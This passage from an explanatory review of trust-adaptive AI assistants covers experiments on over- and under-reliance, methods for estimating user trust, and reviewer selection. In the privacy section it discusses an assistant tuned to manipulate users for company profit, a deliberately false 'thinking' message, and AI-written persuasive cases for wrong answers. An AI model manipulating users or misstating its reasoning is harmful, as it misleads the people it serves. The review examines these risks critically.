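Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. It answered each science question ten times and gave the most common answer. Its counter-arguments came from runs that had reached the other answer. With the adaptive assistant, over-reliance at moments of high trust was 42%, compared with 56% for the ordinary one, and under-reliance at moments of low trust was 44%, compared with 65%.

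Adapting help to a user's trust is justified only if it works better than giving everyone the same help. Counter-explanations on every question generally helped less than adaptive ones, and they did worse than none when the AI was overconfident and trust was high. Supporting explanations on every question made doctors less accurate. These results favour adaptation, but the significance tests compared the adaptive assistant only with no help.

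The groups were also small, with 20 doctors or 30 members of the public in each. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the moments of high or low trust, so a few people who were always trusting or always sceptical could strongly affect the results. The assistant's behaviour can also change trust, so the people who reported high trust in one group may have differed from those who did so in another.

### Can a system tell how much someone trusts it?

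Few people will rate their trust after every question, so a practical system would have to estimate it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods. One simply used the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. Another kept a running score:

new score = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old score

Here the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how quickly past outcomes lose weight in the score. The best of the five methods had a correlation of 0.51 with people's own ratings. None was good at spotting very high or low trust, and none scored above 0.5 on the usual measure, F1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

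One likely reason is that the simple formulas mostly tracked how well the AI had performed, which is the same for trusting and sceptical users who see the same answers. The formulas also require knowing which answers were right, and ordinary users lack that information.

A questionnaire on general trust would avoid this problem, because people could fill it in once, before they start. But none of these experiments used one to decide who got which help, and the scores may be too weakly related to behaviour to target help well. Suppose a company gives extra checks to the third of its staff with the highest general trust, hoping to reach the third who over-rely most. Picking staff at random would reach 33% of that group. If the correlation between trust and over-reliance is 0.12, as in the earlier example, using the questionnaire would reach about 38%. A correlation of 0.3 would raise that to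 about 46%, which still leaves out more than half of the group.

It is not even certain whether people who are generally more trusting rely on advice more or less. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who trusted the advice in that situation relied on it more, but people with a higher propensity to trust relied on it less.

Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be harmless when the AI is much better than the user at a task. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 counter-explanations will argue against a correct answer, and users may soon learn to skip them.

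For many uses, it would be better to fit the help to the answer than to the user's trust. A system that estimates a 60% chance that its answer is right can ask every user to check it, and an answer about drug doses should be checked whoever reads it. Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest saving cognitive forcing for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, though they would consider the user's need for cognition as well as the AI's uncertainty. Trust is most useful for choosing between kinds of help, such as showing a counter-argument to someone who accepts everything or a supporting explanation to someone who rejects everything.

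### Privacy and manipulation

A record of how readily someone believes an AI also shows how easily others could mislead that person. An employer could use it in appraisals, and an advertiser could use it to find the people least likely to check a claim. If users could choose between a "challenge me" and a "convince me" setting, no such record would need to be stored, but the people who most need challenging may be the least likely to choose the first.

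The same technique can serve the company instead of the user. A company that earns more when people use its assistant has a reason to keep the half that wins over sceptics and drop the half that slows down enthusiasts. Srinivasan and Thomason oppose using trust estimates to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. Yet their own experiments came close to manipulation. The "thinking" message was false, because the AI did no extra reasoning during those ten seconds. For the supporting explanations, they had GPT-4o write a convincing case for every possible answer, including the wrong ones.

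### Choosing reviewers by attitude

Employers could instead select reviewers by their attitudes to AI. Because sceptics caught more errors in the emissions task, Beck and colleagues suggest measuring these attitudes in advance and choosing a varied group. They also warn that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably, may miss errors when they evaluate AI systems themselves.

Variety may add less than it seems to. Take users A and B again, who accept 80% and 40% of wrong answers and 95% and 75% of right ones. Suppose that two reviewers independently check 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and that either can flag an output for a closer look:

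| Pair of reviewers | Errors that neither flags | Right outputs that at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| Two like A | 32 | 93 |
| One of each | 16 | 273 |
| Two like B | 8 | 416 |

The mixed pair falls between the other two. A varied group has a special advantage only if trusting and sceptical people notice different errors, which the emissions study did not test. Real pairs would also miss more errors than the table shows, because reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

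Selecting staff by attitude also has the practical problem that applicants who know the employer wants sceptics can answer the questionnaire accordingly. It would be fairer and more accurate to test applicants on a sample of the real work that mixes right and wrong outputs, and to count how often they accept wrong ones and reject right ones. The test has to be fairly long, because with ten wrong outputs the standard error of the share a person accepts can be as high as 16 percentage points, while with forty it is at most 8.
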